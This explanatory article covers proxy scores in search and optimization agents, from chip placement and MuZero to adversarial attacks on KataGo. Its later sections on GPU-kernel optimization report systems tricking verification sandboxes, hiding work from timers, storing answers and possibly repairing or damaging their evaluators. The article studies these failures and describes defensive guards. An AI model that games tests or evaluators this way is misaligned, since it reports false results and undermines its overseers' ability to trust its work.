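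Chen and Han trained a network, PPAPlace, on 5,000 layouts measured after global routing. It receives the positions of standard cells as well as macros and can calculate how moving each component would change the predicted timing. DREAMPlace uses these predictions while it arranges the chip, and a further step adjusts the macros. On the five test circuits, this reduced worst slack by 22 percent and total slack by 51 percent compared with Hier-RTLMP. Chen and Han chose two of the settings using one of those circuits, so its result is not a fully independent test.

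The network is a less reliable proxy on layouts unlike those it was trained on. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with measured worst slack on new layouts from DREAMPlace, which produced its training data, but only 0.61 on layouts from Hier-RTLMP.

Chen and Han also measured what happens when an optimizer follows the predictions too far. On one circuit, the adjustment step improved the true worst slack from 0.82 to 0.76 of Hier-RTLMP's over the first 20 steps. After step 22 it began to get worse, because the layout no longer resembled the training examples. Giving the prediction more weight in DREAMPlace had a similar effect:

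| Weight on predicted timing | True worst slack, relative to Hier-RTLMP |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.92 |
| 0.005 | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 |

The program keeps the layout with the best predicted timing from all the steps. This protects against steps that worsen the predicted timing, but not against errors in the network's predictions. Running global routing on a few of the layouts would catch those errors, and would take about 12 minutes per layout.

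### A poor proxy or an exploited one

These studies show that wirelength is a poor proxy for timing, and that AlphaChip's cost function can be too. They do not show AlphaChip exploiting its cost function the way the agent steering the boat in CoastRunners exploited the game's points. Nobody has reported AlphaChip taking advantage of an error in the congestion estimate or interfering with the program that calculates the cost.

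The superblue4 layout comes closer to exploitation, because WireMask-EA kept the connections between macros short while the chip as a whole needed far more wire than another program's layout. But WireMask-EA has no information about the standard cells, and this comparison doesn't show whether total wirelength rose as the search progressed or was high from the start.

PPAPlace provides the best evidence of a program pushing a placement score too far, since Chen and Han tracked the true timing during a single optimization and saw it improve and then worsen. The damage was small, since stopping after 50 steps instead of 30 changed the final worst slack only from 0.76 to 0.77. The timing worsened because the program relied on a network's predictions outside the network's training data.

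A similar experiment on AlphaChip would take layouts at regular intervals during one training run and route them. If timing stopped improving while the proxy cost kept falling, further training would be wasted, and if timing got worse, the agent would be improving its score by making the chip worse. Cheng and colleagues' 30 layouts come from AlphaChip, but a single correlation across all of them cannot distinguish between these outcomes.

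## Simulators, learned models and value estimates

PPAPlace made a chip's timing worse when it followed its network's predictions too far from the layouts the network was trained on. An agent that plans with a simulator or a learned model runs the same risk, because it chooses actions by their predicted results. If the predictions overrate certain states, the agent will tend to choose actions that lead to them.

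### A planner with a badly modelled route

Suppose a program must choose between a main road and 20 mountain tracks for a delivery. The main road takes 30 minutes, and the simulator predicts this exactly. Each track takes 40 minutes, but the simulator has little data on the tracks, so each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The predictions are still right on average.

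A single track has a 16 percent chance of looking faster than the main road. With five tracks, the chance that at least one looks faster is 58 percent, and with 20 it is 97 percent. On average, the fastest-looking of the 20 is predicted to take 21 minutes, but the delivery takes 40. A planner that considered only one track would usually have chosen the main road, so the wider search made the delivery slower.

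This is another case of the optimizer's curse, but here the errors are larger for some routes than for others, so the planner favours the routes that the simulator models worst.

The planner would correct some of these errors if it made real trips, but not if it ran only in the simulator. About three of the 20 tracks look faster than the main road, so it would waste about three trips before settling on the road. It would never try a track that wrongly looks slow, so that error would persist, as with AlphaDev's latency estimates.

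A designer who knows how unreliable each prediction is can add a penalty for it. If the planner adds two standard deviations to every predicted time, a track must have a prediction below 10 minutes to beat the main road. The chance that any of the 20 tracks does so is under 3 percent. However, there is also a more than 90 percent chance that the planner would reject a track that really takes 25 minutes.

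Designers can also keep the planner close to routes it has used before, have a separate program reject implausible routes, or try the chosen route and go back to the old one if the old one was faster. Designers have used all of these guards in real systems.

### The accuracy of MuZero's model

MuZero trains its model on its own games, so it has the most data about the moves it usually makes. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues measured how accurate the model is for other moves. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward the model predicted for a given sequence of actions with the total the game gave.

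When the agent behaved as usual, the model predicted the next few steps almost perfectly. Its errors grew as it predicted further ahead, up to ten steps in the first two games and five in Breakout.

They then tested every possible action sequence of a fixed length, including ones the agent would rarely choose. Cart Pole has two actions, so there are 256 sequences of eight steps. In all three games, the less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. The pattern seemed clearer with more training, possibly because the agent's behaviour became less varied.

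Models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agent learned later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This limits what planning can achieve, because searching more deeply in a model won't find an excellent policy if the model predicts a low reward for it.

To test planning directly, He and colleagues replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the search depended more on the model. They ran this search both with the policy network's guidance and without it, in which case the search treated all actions as equally promising.

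| Game | Search without the policy network | Search with the policy network |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some extent, but much worse than with the true rules | Better than the policy network alone |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Better than the policy network alone |
| Breakout | Failed completely | No better than the policy network alone |

The policy network helps because the search gives rarely tried actions a bonus proportional to the probability the network assigns them. After 100 visits, an untried action gets a bonus of about 3.1 if four actions are equally likely, but only 0.125 if the network gives it a probability of 0.01. The search therefore rarely explores unfamiliar actions, whose results the model predicts badly. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues confirmed that the model's predictions were more accurate along the paths the search explored with the policy network's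 guidance.

In AlphaZero, the policy network saves search effort. In MuZero, it also protects the search from the model's errors, although it makes the search less likely to discover something new. This protection weakens as visits accumulate, because the search relies more on estimated values and less on the policy network.

These experiments show that the model predicts poorly in unfamiliar situations, but not that the search exploited its errors. He and colleagues measured the size of each error but didn't separate overestimates from underestimates, and a search exploits only overestimates. MuZero also keeps playing the real game during training, so if it chooses an overrated action, the true reward can correct the model.

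### KataGo's exploitable value estimate

Go has an exact result, but a program can't search every line of play to the end, so it estimates the value of the positions where its search stops. Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that these estimates can be badly wrong. They attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play and chooses moves with MCTS, much as AlphaZero does.

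Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Like KataGo, the adversary used tree search, but it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's own network. It had no access to the network's weights and could only make legal moves.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues blocked this tactic with a hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained another adversary against the protected version. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring.

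KataGo is already far stronger than any human when its search makes 4,096 visits per move, but the second adversary beat it in 97 percent of games at that setting. KataGo still lost 82 percent of games with a million visits per move and 72 percent with ten million. Ten million visits would take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

Amateurs can beat the adversary, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misevaluates the ring. For most of a typical game, KataGo's value network put KataGo's chance of winning above 99 percent, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. More search helped somewhat, but the search evaluates future positions with the same network, and most of those positions contain the same ring. One member of the team, an expert Go player, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90 percent of games against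 a top-ranked KataGo program online.

Wang and colleagues therefore observed an opponent exploiting a value estimate. The score was sound, since the adversary did win under the rules. Self-play had not corrected the estimate, probably because such positions rarely arose when KataGo played itself. An agent that compresses video or sorts numbers has no opponent looking for errors in its value estimates, but its own search favors high values, so it may find positions that the network overrates.

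### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting some self-play games, 0.08 percent at first, from positions with these rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against a newer KataGo network, and the adversary won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later networks and tried two other defences. The first alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The second was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type was the cause of the weakness. The team trained new adversaries against each defence. *Beyond the Board* (2024) gives a further result for the December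 2023 network.

| Defence | Visits per move by the defender | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | 65,536 | 27% |
| More such positions (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

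The percentages are not a fair ranking of the defences, because the adversaries received different amounts of training, but every defence failed against a new adversary. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that used no ring. In it, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then prevented it from recapturing. This attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it worked less well against deeper search.

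In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. The network learned to handle the particular rings in its training games but didn't generalize to slightly different ones, which human players find no harder to defend against. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because an agent that faces only itself has little reason to explore positions with such rings.

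Designers of other search agents can expect a similar limit when they add a model's known errors to its training data. This repairs those errors, but a new search may find others of the same kind.

### Memory mapping with MuZero

In *Optimizing Memory Mapping Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Sazanovich and colleagues (2023) applied MuZero to a problem where the real score takes too long to measure during training. Google's TPU v4i chip has a small fast memory and a large slow one. XLA, which compiles machine-learning programs for the chip, has to decide which blocks of data (buffers) to put in the fast memory and when. Testing one plan requires compiling the program, which can take tens of minutes.

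The MMap-MuZero agent goes through the buffers in the order that the program uses them. For each buffer, it can copy the data into fast memory, reuse data that is already there, or leave the data in slow memory. It chooses using tree search, with 400 simulations per decision.

The reward for putting a buffer into fast memory is the time this should save. Before training, Wang and colleagues ran each instruction on the real chip with different combinations of its buffers in fast memory, varying up to eight buffers, or at most 256 combinations. For example, an instruction might take 10 microseconds with everything in slow memory, 7 with only buffer A in fast memory, 8 with only buffer B, and 6 with both. If the agent places A first, its reward is 3 for A and then 1 for B. These add up to the true saving of 4, whereas adding the separate savings of 3 and 2 would give 5.

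The rewards are based on real measurements, but only of single instructions. In the game, the chip moves one buffer at a time and these transfers never delay the calculation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the real chip doesn't always behave this way. The sum of the rewards is therefore a proxy for the speed of the whole program.

Wang and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of 60 programs, took the plan with the highest reward, and timed the compiled program on the chip. With MMap-MuZero's plans, 33 programs ran faster than with XLA's, but the average gain was only 0.59 percent because some of the others became much slower. For the three best and three worst results, they also took ten plans from different stages of training and compared the plans' rewards with their measured running times. A perfect reward would have a correlation of −1 with running time.

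| Program | Speed relative to XLA's plan | Correlation of reward with running time |
|---|---|---|
| inference_lstm | 1.88 | −1.00 |
| wavenet_coherent_batch32 | 1.33 | −1.00 |
| alexnet_train_batch_32 | 1.17 | −0.96 |
| mlperf_nmt_1_shard_batch_64 | 0.79 | −0.54 |
| rnn_6 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| rnn_7 | 0.49 | −0.08 |

This is close to the experiment needed to settle whether AlphaChip's proxy cost misleads it late in training. The reward was a poor proxy for rnn_6 and rnn_7, where a higher reward did not make the program faster and the final plans took about twice as long as XLA's. The data do not show exploitation, because that would require a clearly positive correlation between reward and running time, and the correlations are close to zero. With only ten plans per program, even a correlation of −0.54 could be due to chance. The six programs are also extreme cases, so we can't tell from them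 how often the reward fails.

To guard against bad plans, Wang and colleagues propose also running XLA's usual method, timing both results and keeping the faster one. This raised the average gain from 0.59 to 4.05 percent, and no program became slower. Like routing a few finished chip layouts, this check uses the slow measurement only at the end. Timing several of the agent's high-reward plans might have helped further, especially where the reward was a poor guide.

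The agent could also reach dead ends, where no remaining action would satisfy the memory limits. At first, it lost its entire reward for the game when this happened, and it struggled to learn which earlier decision had caused the dead end. Wang and colleagues therefore had it keep a backup of an earlier state from which it could always finish by leaving the remaining buffers in slow memory. When the agent reaches a dead end, it returns to the backup, moves the conflicting buffers to slow memory and continues.

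### Data-centre scheduling with AlphaEvolve

Google used a simulator more directly when it applied AlphaEvolve to its data centres. AlphaEvolve has no AlphaZero-style tree search. In the data centres, a program called Borg assigns computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while it still has free processors, those processors sit idle because no further job fits. AlphaEvolve wrote rules for ranking the machines that could take a new job, and its evaluator ran each rule in a simulation of the data centres based on past records of jobs and machines.

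The rule that Google adopted gives each machine the score

score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. If a job would use half of each, the score is −3. If it would use half of the processor capacity but only an eighth of the memory, the score is −4.875. Borg prefers the first machine, where the job leaves processors and memory in balance.

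Google guarded against simulator errors in three ways. Borg decides which machines can run a job before the rule ranks them, so a bad rule could waste capacity but could not assign a job to an unsuitable machine. Engineers also tested the rule on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not used in its search, then introduced it and measured the results in the real data centres.

Those measurements agreed with the simulation. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide. This measured gain is stronger evidence than a good simulated score, but Google published no simulated figure to compare it with, so outsiders can't tell how closely the simulator predicted it. Google reported no case of AlphaEvolve exploiting the simulator. The rule's short formula may have helped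 prevent this, since it can fit few of the simulator's peculiarities and engineers can read it before they use it.

### Rejecting implausible chemical reactions

Chemists often plan how to make a molecule by working backwards. They look for a reaction that would produce the molecule from simpler ones, then do the same for those until they can obtain every ingredient. *Learning to Plan Chemical Syntheses* (Segler, Preuss and Waller, 2017; a version appeared in *Nature* in 2018) automated this process with MCTS. Each move replaces a molecule with simpler ones that should react to form it, and the search succeeds when only available ingredients remain.

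A computer can check exactly whether an ingredient is in a catalogue, but whether the reactions would work is much less certain. Segler and colleagues extracted 301,671 general rules from 12.4 million published reactions. A rule describes only the atoms and bonds that change, so it may match a molecule in which some other part would spoil the reaction. About 46,000 rules match a typical molecule, and a search that could use all of them could "solve" many molecules with reactions that fail in practice.

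Two networks limit the moves. A policy network, trained on published reactions, proposes at most 50 of the most promising rules. A filter network then predicts whether each proposed reaction would work, and the search discards those predicted to fail.

The filter needed examples of failed reactions, which chemists rarely publish. Segler and colleagues generated 100 million artificial ones, for example by making a known reaction happen at the wrong place in a molecule. On newer reactions, the filter gave a real reaction a higher score than an artificial failure about 99 percent of the time. This doesn't show how well it rejects the mistakes a search would find, which may differ from the artificial failures. The filter also doesn't account for catalysts and reaction conditions, which can decide whether a reaction works.

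Even if each accepted step had an independent 95 percent chance of working, a six-step route would work only 74 percent of the time.

Segler and colleagues tested the search on 497 molecules that chemists first reported after 2014, using networks trained only on earlier reactions. They compared MCTS with best-first search, which always extends the most promising partial route so far:

| Search method | Solved within 5 seconds | Solved within 60 seconds |
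|---|---|---|
| MCTS with neural networks | Over 80% | 92% |
| Best-first search with the policy network | 40% | 71% |
| Best-first search with a hand-written score | 0% | 4% |

Here "solved" means that the program found a route to available ingredients. The figure therefore measures how well the program searches under its own rules, and a faulty filter could raise it by letting through impossible shortcuts. In a second test, of plausibility, chemists could not distinguish the program's routes from published ones. Neither test required anyone to carry out a route in a laboratory. Segler and colleagues did not report that the search exploited the filter, but these tests might not have revealed it.

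### Penalizing states that the simulator models badly

Controllers for nuclear fusion experiments have been tested on real machines. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold extremely hot plasma in a ring-shaped chamber. Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network in a simulator to control these fields, and published the results in *Nature* in 2022. The network turns raw magnetic measurements directly into commands, without tree search. Plasma instabilities can grow within milliseconds, as *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) notes, so there is little time to look ahead.

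The controller learned entirely in simulation, so no real experiment could correct it during training. Degrave and colleagues therefore penalized states that they knew the simulator modelled badly. The controller then controlled plasma in TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland.

This guard depends on physicists knowing where the simulator is wrong. Only tests on the real machine can reveal errors they are unaware of. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) lists several disadvantages of reinforcement learning compared with conventional controllers, including lower accuracy and a lasting gap between the plasma's state and its target. Changes to the network and its training reduced these problems in simulation, and new experiments on TCV confirmed the improvement. A controller can miss its target for many reasons, so the original inaccuracy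 is not evidence that it had exploited the simulator.

Other researchers have since trained a controller for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, using a different simulator that models the plasma's magnetic and thermal behaviour together. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites a 2026 demonstration of this approach on the real machine.

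## What the agent is able to change

A plasma controller can only send commands to magnets. It may benefit from errors in its simulator, but it cannot rewrite the simulator or the code that calculates its reward. A program that writes other programs may have more freedom, because the evaluator has to run the code it is given. Language models that write code for graphics processors (GPUs) have repeatedly exploited this to get false results from timers and correctness checks.

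### Instructions, compression settings and grid squares

AlphaDev, MuZero-RC and AlphaChip (which has no tree search) each choose from a fixed list of actions:

| Agent | One action | What the evaluator does with the result | What the output could exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDev | Append one processor instruction | Runs the program on test inputs, and counts its instructions or times it | Inputs missing from the tests, or the ideal conditions of the timing runs |
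| MuZero-RC | Pick a whole number from 0 to 255 for the next frame | Encodes the video and measures its size and PSNR | Picture faults that PSNR underrates |
| AlphaChip | Pick a grid square for the next macro | Places the standard cells and calculates the proxy cost | Errors in the estimates of wirelength, congestion and density |

The last column lists possibilities. Nobody has confirmed that any of the three agents exploited its score in these ways.

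An agent with few actions can still produce a huge number of outputs. For a 150-frame clip, MuZero-RC can choose among 256¹⁵⁰ sequences (about 10³⁶¹), which gives it many chances to exploit a weakness in PSNR. But the encoder uses every number in the sequence as a compression setting, and no setting changes how the evaluator measures the bitrate. Similarly, AlphaChip's evaluator treats the agent's output only as positions on a chip.

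AlphaDev outputs a program that a processor executes, which could be more dangerous because an ordinary program can use the operating system to open files or stop other programs. Mankowitz and colleagues gave AlphaDev only a subset of instructions, such as moves, comparisons and jumps, and timed its programs with a separate service. They don't discuss tampering, but a program built from these instructions has no evident way to reach the clock, the expected answers or the stored score.

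This protection assumes that the evaluator has no serious bugs, such as the one that lets Super Mario players run arbitrary code. A video encoder is also complicated software, although nobody has reported that MuZero-RC triggered such a bug.

### AlphaDev's six pruning rules

Mankowitz and colleagues narrowed AlphaDev's choices further with six rules. They label only the third and fifth as excluding illegal instructions:

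| Rule | What it does |
|---|---|
| 1. Read memory locations in increasing order | Saves effort by removing programs that differ only in reading order |
| 2. Allocate registers in increasing order | Saves effort by removing programs that differ only in which register holds which value |
| 3. Do not compare or conditionally move to a memory location | Excludes illegal instructions |
| 4. Read and write each memory location only once | Saves effort by removing repeated transfers |
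| 5. Do not use a register before it holds a value | Excludes illegal instructions |
| 6. Do not make two comparisons in a row | Saves effort, because the second comparison overwrites the result of the first |

The first two rules greatly reduce the search. A program can load three values into three registers in 36 ways, since there are six reading orders and six ways to assign the registers. The rules allow only one of these 36 ways, and for five values they allow only one of 14,400. The drawback of the fourth rule is that it also excludes correct programs that store an intermediate result in memory and read it back later.

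Mankowitz and colleagues introduced the rules to shrink the search and speed up learning. The fifth rule may also prevent a false success, because an unused register can contain a value left over from earlier work, possibly the right answer. *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to a benchmark for GPU code, lists a similar failure in which some programs written by language models did no work and the evaluator read their "output" from reused memory.

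### AlphaEvolve's fixed evaluator

AlphaEvolve, which has no AlphaZero-style tree search, can write almost any Python code, but only within a marked part of a program. According to Bérczi, the user supplies an "evolve block" that the system may rewrite, a prompt for the language model, and an evaluator that stays the same throughout a run.

Bérczi illustrates this with the problem of fitting equal circles into a unit square. The evolve block proposes only the centres. The evaluator then scores them by the largest radius that fits, which is the shortest distance from a centre to an edge or half the shortest distance between two centres, whichever is smaller. For two circles centred at (0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75), these values are 0.25 and 0.354, so the score is 0.25. Moving the centres to (0.293, 0.293) and (0.707, 0.707) raises it to 0.293. If the program could report its own radius, AlphaEvolve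 could get a better score by evolving a program that reports a false one.

A fixed evaluator can still be wrong. AlphaEvolve exploited the gaps between sample points in Georgiev and colleagues' evaluators without changing the evaluators themselves. An evaluator can also pass the program too much information, as when Bérczi's early ranking functions used signals of elapsed time.

Limiting where a model may edit does not limit what its code can do when it runs. A Python function can normally read files and change other parts of the running program. To prevent this, a user has to isolate the function as well as mark which code the model may edit.

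Users change the evaluator between runs. Bérczi ran about eleven experiments on ranking functions, each lasting between three hours and two days, and spent more time revising the tests, inputs and scoring than doing anything else. In later work on combinatorics, Bérczi found that several short runs worked better than one long run, partly because they gave more chances to close loopholes. Language models also wrote much of the evaluator code, which Bérczi checked and edited. A mistake in that code could affect the score of every candidate.

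### The AI CUDA Engineer

Systems that optimize GPU code often write a whole program, called a kernel, that performs a calculation such as matrix multiplication. The usual goal is to produce the same results as PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, in less time. The evaluator may run the kernel alongside its own timer and correctness checks.

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search rather than AlphaZero-style tree search. Sakana AI reported that it could translate more than 90 percent of PyTorch operations into CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs, and that about 75 percent ran faster than the original. The company advertised speedups of 10 to 100 times.

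Outside analysts tried but failed to verify the speedups Sakana AI claimed for its AI CUDA Engineer. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then acknowledged that such a system "can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox". The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. It thus interfered with the evaluator, which is more serious than finding an output that the score overrates.

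Sakana AI has since reworked the project around a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench. Its paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, says that existing benchmarks have "exploitable loopholes" and too little variety in their tests. The paper still reports kernels faster than PyTorch's, but its abstract no longer gives a headline speedup. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), the robust-kbench paper showed kernels passing an older benchmark's checks with false speedups of 50 to 120 times. Some had fixed answers for particular inputs, and others relied on assumptions about a neural network's weights.

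### CUDA-L1

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model by reinforcement learning, without tree search, and rewarded it for the speed of its code. They used KernelBench, a collection of 250 GPU programming tasks. In their first version, the model's code for 82 tasks (32.8 percent) exploited the timer by moving work to a part of the GPU that the timer did not monitor. They reported an overall speedup of 18 times.

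After Li and colleagues corrected the timing and strengthened the training, the average speedup was 3.12 times and the median was 1.42 times. The average is higher because a few tasks improved much more than the rest, one by a factor of 120. The researchers counted 226 of the 250 tasks as faster than PyTorch.

Li and colleagues also found programs that made the problem smaller before solving it, and others that reused earlier answers, which were occasionally close enough to pass. Users on GitHub, a site for sharing code, discovered that one program postponed its calculation until the timer had stopped. The correctness check then triggered the calculation and found the right answer. Li and colleagues had told the model not to reuse results or change the problem's size, but concluded that instructions alone were not enough to stop timing exploits.

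A large speedup can also be genuine. One task multiplied a diagonal matrix (one with zeros everywhere off the diagonal) by another matrix. The original code performed a full matrix multiplication. The model made the task 64 times faster by multiplying each row of the second matrix by the corresponding diagonal entry instead. A rule that rejected every speedup above 18 times would have discarded this result.

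### How common false speedups are

In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia ran a language-model agent on 235 GPU tasks taken from real AI models, and their checks flagged 14.5 percent of its submissions for reward hacking. This is the best recent count of attempts to game an evaluator, but it covers only one agent and the hacking that the checks could detect. The researchers had also removed tasks whose wording let an agent get a high speedup without writing a faster kernel, so the rate might differ on unfiltered tasks.

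*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on KernelBench with stricter checks. Shortcuts that depended on the test inputs affected 11.6 percent of problems. The best model, GPT-5.5, had an average speedup over PyTorch of 1.43 under the standard rules but 0.88 under the stricter ones, meaning its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

Most of that drop came from a faster PyTorch baseline, not from exploits. The standard benchmark ran PyTorch without an acceleration feature that users can turn on with one line of code. Turning it on made PyTorch more than 1.5 times as fast on 24 percent of the problems. CUDA-L1's average speedup of 3.12 times was also measured against KernelBench's default baseline, so it may overstate the benefit for people who use the feature.

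*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher rate with a broader definition. It counts an optimization as reward hacking if the kernel ran faster in an isolated test but did not speed up the training of a complete neural network. By this measure, 73.8 percent of KernelBench optimizations were reward hacking. The count includes legitimate kernels that didn't help the full program, so it mainly shows that isolated speed is a poor proxy for training speed.

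| Source | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Tasks with code that exploited the timer, before the correction | 32.8% |
| Lin and colleagues | Agent submissions that the checks flagged | 14.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Problems affected by input-dependent shortcuts | 11.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Optimizations that helped in isolation but not in full training | 73.8% |

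Zhao and colleagues also found that more search widened the gap between success on the isolated test and success in full training, from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Their agent searched a tree of complete programs, but without AlphaZero's trained networks.

In a separate task, a similar search had to produce a C compiler. One branch contained a real 7,900-line compiler, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Another contained a 2,900-line table of stored answers, which passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because it had the higher visible score. Such deliberate exploits were rare, and most failures came from programs that handled each feature separately but could not combine them.

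In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the rate of reward hacking can also fall. Their system rewrote its own agent's code and kept the versions with the best private scores, which the agent could not see. On GPU tasks not used in this selection, the rate fell from 55 to 32 percent, compared with 39 percent for a human-engineered agent. These rates use the broad definition of reward hacking. With only 38 test cases, the difference between 39 and 32 percent is about three cases.

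### What each guard catches

Designers can combine several guards, each of which leaves some failures uncaught:

| Guard | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted actions | Most interference with the evaluator | Errors in the score |
| Isolated evaluator | Code that tries to alter the timer, tests or recorded score | Permitted outputs that the score overrates |
| Fresh inputs | Stored answers and shortcuts that depend on the test values | Shortcuts that also work on the new inputs |
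| Independent re-measurement | Lucky timings and faults in the first method | Faults that both measurements share |
| Human review | Code that plainly does something other than the task | Subtle faults, and code too long to read |

Lin and colleagues isolate the evaluator by running submissions in separate processes. They also lock the GPU's clock speed, clear its cache and scan the submitted code for known tricks. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) keeps its timing and accuracy programs in processes that the kernel cannot reach. It also installs each kernel in a complete system for running language models and measures how long the system takes to respond. If a kernel hides work from a simple timer, that work then either delays the response or makes it wrong.

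An evaluator can also withhold information. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) hides the name of the reference program and the limits used in the score from the model, so the model can't look up the reference by name or fit its code to the scoring formula.

However, an agent may be able to change a test it cannot see. One private scoring script used by Srikanth and colleagues failed on every test case if a single case failed. Their self-improved agent contained a patch that fixed this, but an agent that can repair its evaluator might also be able to damage it.

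Li and colleagues tested each program on 1,000 random inputs, whereas earlier work used five. A program that fails on 1 percent of inputs would usually pass five tests but almost never pass 1,000. Fresh inputs also need to be varied, because even 1,000 of them could all share a property that the program exploits.

Zhang and colleagues found an example in a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. KernelBench's test values were never negative, so GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned them unchanged and appeared to run 374 times faster. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested programs on inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1.

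They did not vary the input size, because engineers often write kernels for one particular size. *Kernel Contracts* recommends testing other sizes too. Either approach can be right, depending on whether the kernel is meant to work for one size or for all sizes.

Li and colleagues measured a program again on a second GPU if it ran more than three times as fast as PyTorch or more than twice as fast as the previous best. They accepted the result only if the two measurements differed by less than 10 percent. Repeating the measurement catches random errors, but a program that exploits a flaw in the timer on one GPU will probably do the same on another. They fixed the timing exploit by making the timer wait for all the work to finish.

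The hardware's physical limits provide a more independent check. A GPU that can move 8 terabytes per second needs at least 0.125 milliseconds to read a gigabyte, so a program timed at 0.01 milliseconds must be skipping some of the work or distorting the timing. Lin and colleagues calculate a limit of this kind for each task and base a kernel's score on how close it comes to that limit. This check can't detect a false speed that is physically possible.

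Human review works best on short programs. Reviewers checked AlphaDev's sorting routines, each only a few dozen instructions long, before the code entered the LLVM library. Zhao and colleagues warn that coding agents already produce more code than developers can meaningfully read.

Language models can help with this work, but unreliably. Li and colleagues used a second model to inspect sudden jumps in reward, and gave it the three most similar exploits from a database of known cases. Zhao and colleagues asked the agent to review its own work after each improvement. With this review, the rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5 to 59.1 percent on KernelBench but rose from 44.1 to 64.8 percent on a set of programming-contest problems.

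### Whether narrow actions are enough

Limiting an agent to a narrow set of actions does not stop it from exploiting its score. The CoastRunners agent could only steer a boat, and it still found a way to collect points without finishing the race. AlphaEvolve could have exploited the straight lines in the triangle problem just as well even if it could submit only a list of networks.

A narrow set of actions also limits what an agent can discover. AlphaDev could not have found Neri's shorter sorting programs with the instructions it was allowed to use. If CUDA-L1 had been able to adjust only a few settings, it could not have moved work outside what the timer measured, but it would also have missed the 64-fold improvement in the matrix task.

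Designers can allow a wider range of actions if the final check is reliable enough. AlphaProof, for example, writes its proof steps as text, which gives it far more freedom than choosing a grid square. Its designers can allow this because Lean checks the finished proof again, outside the search.
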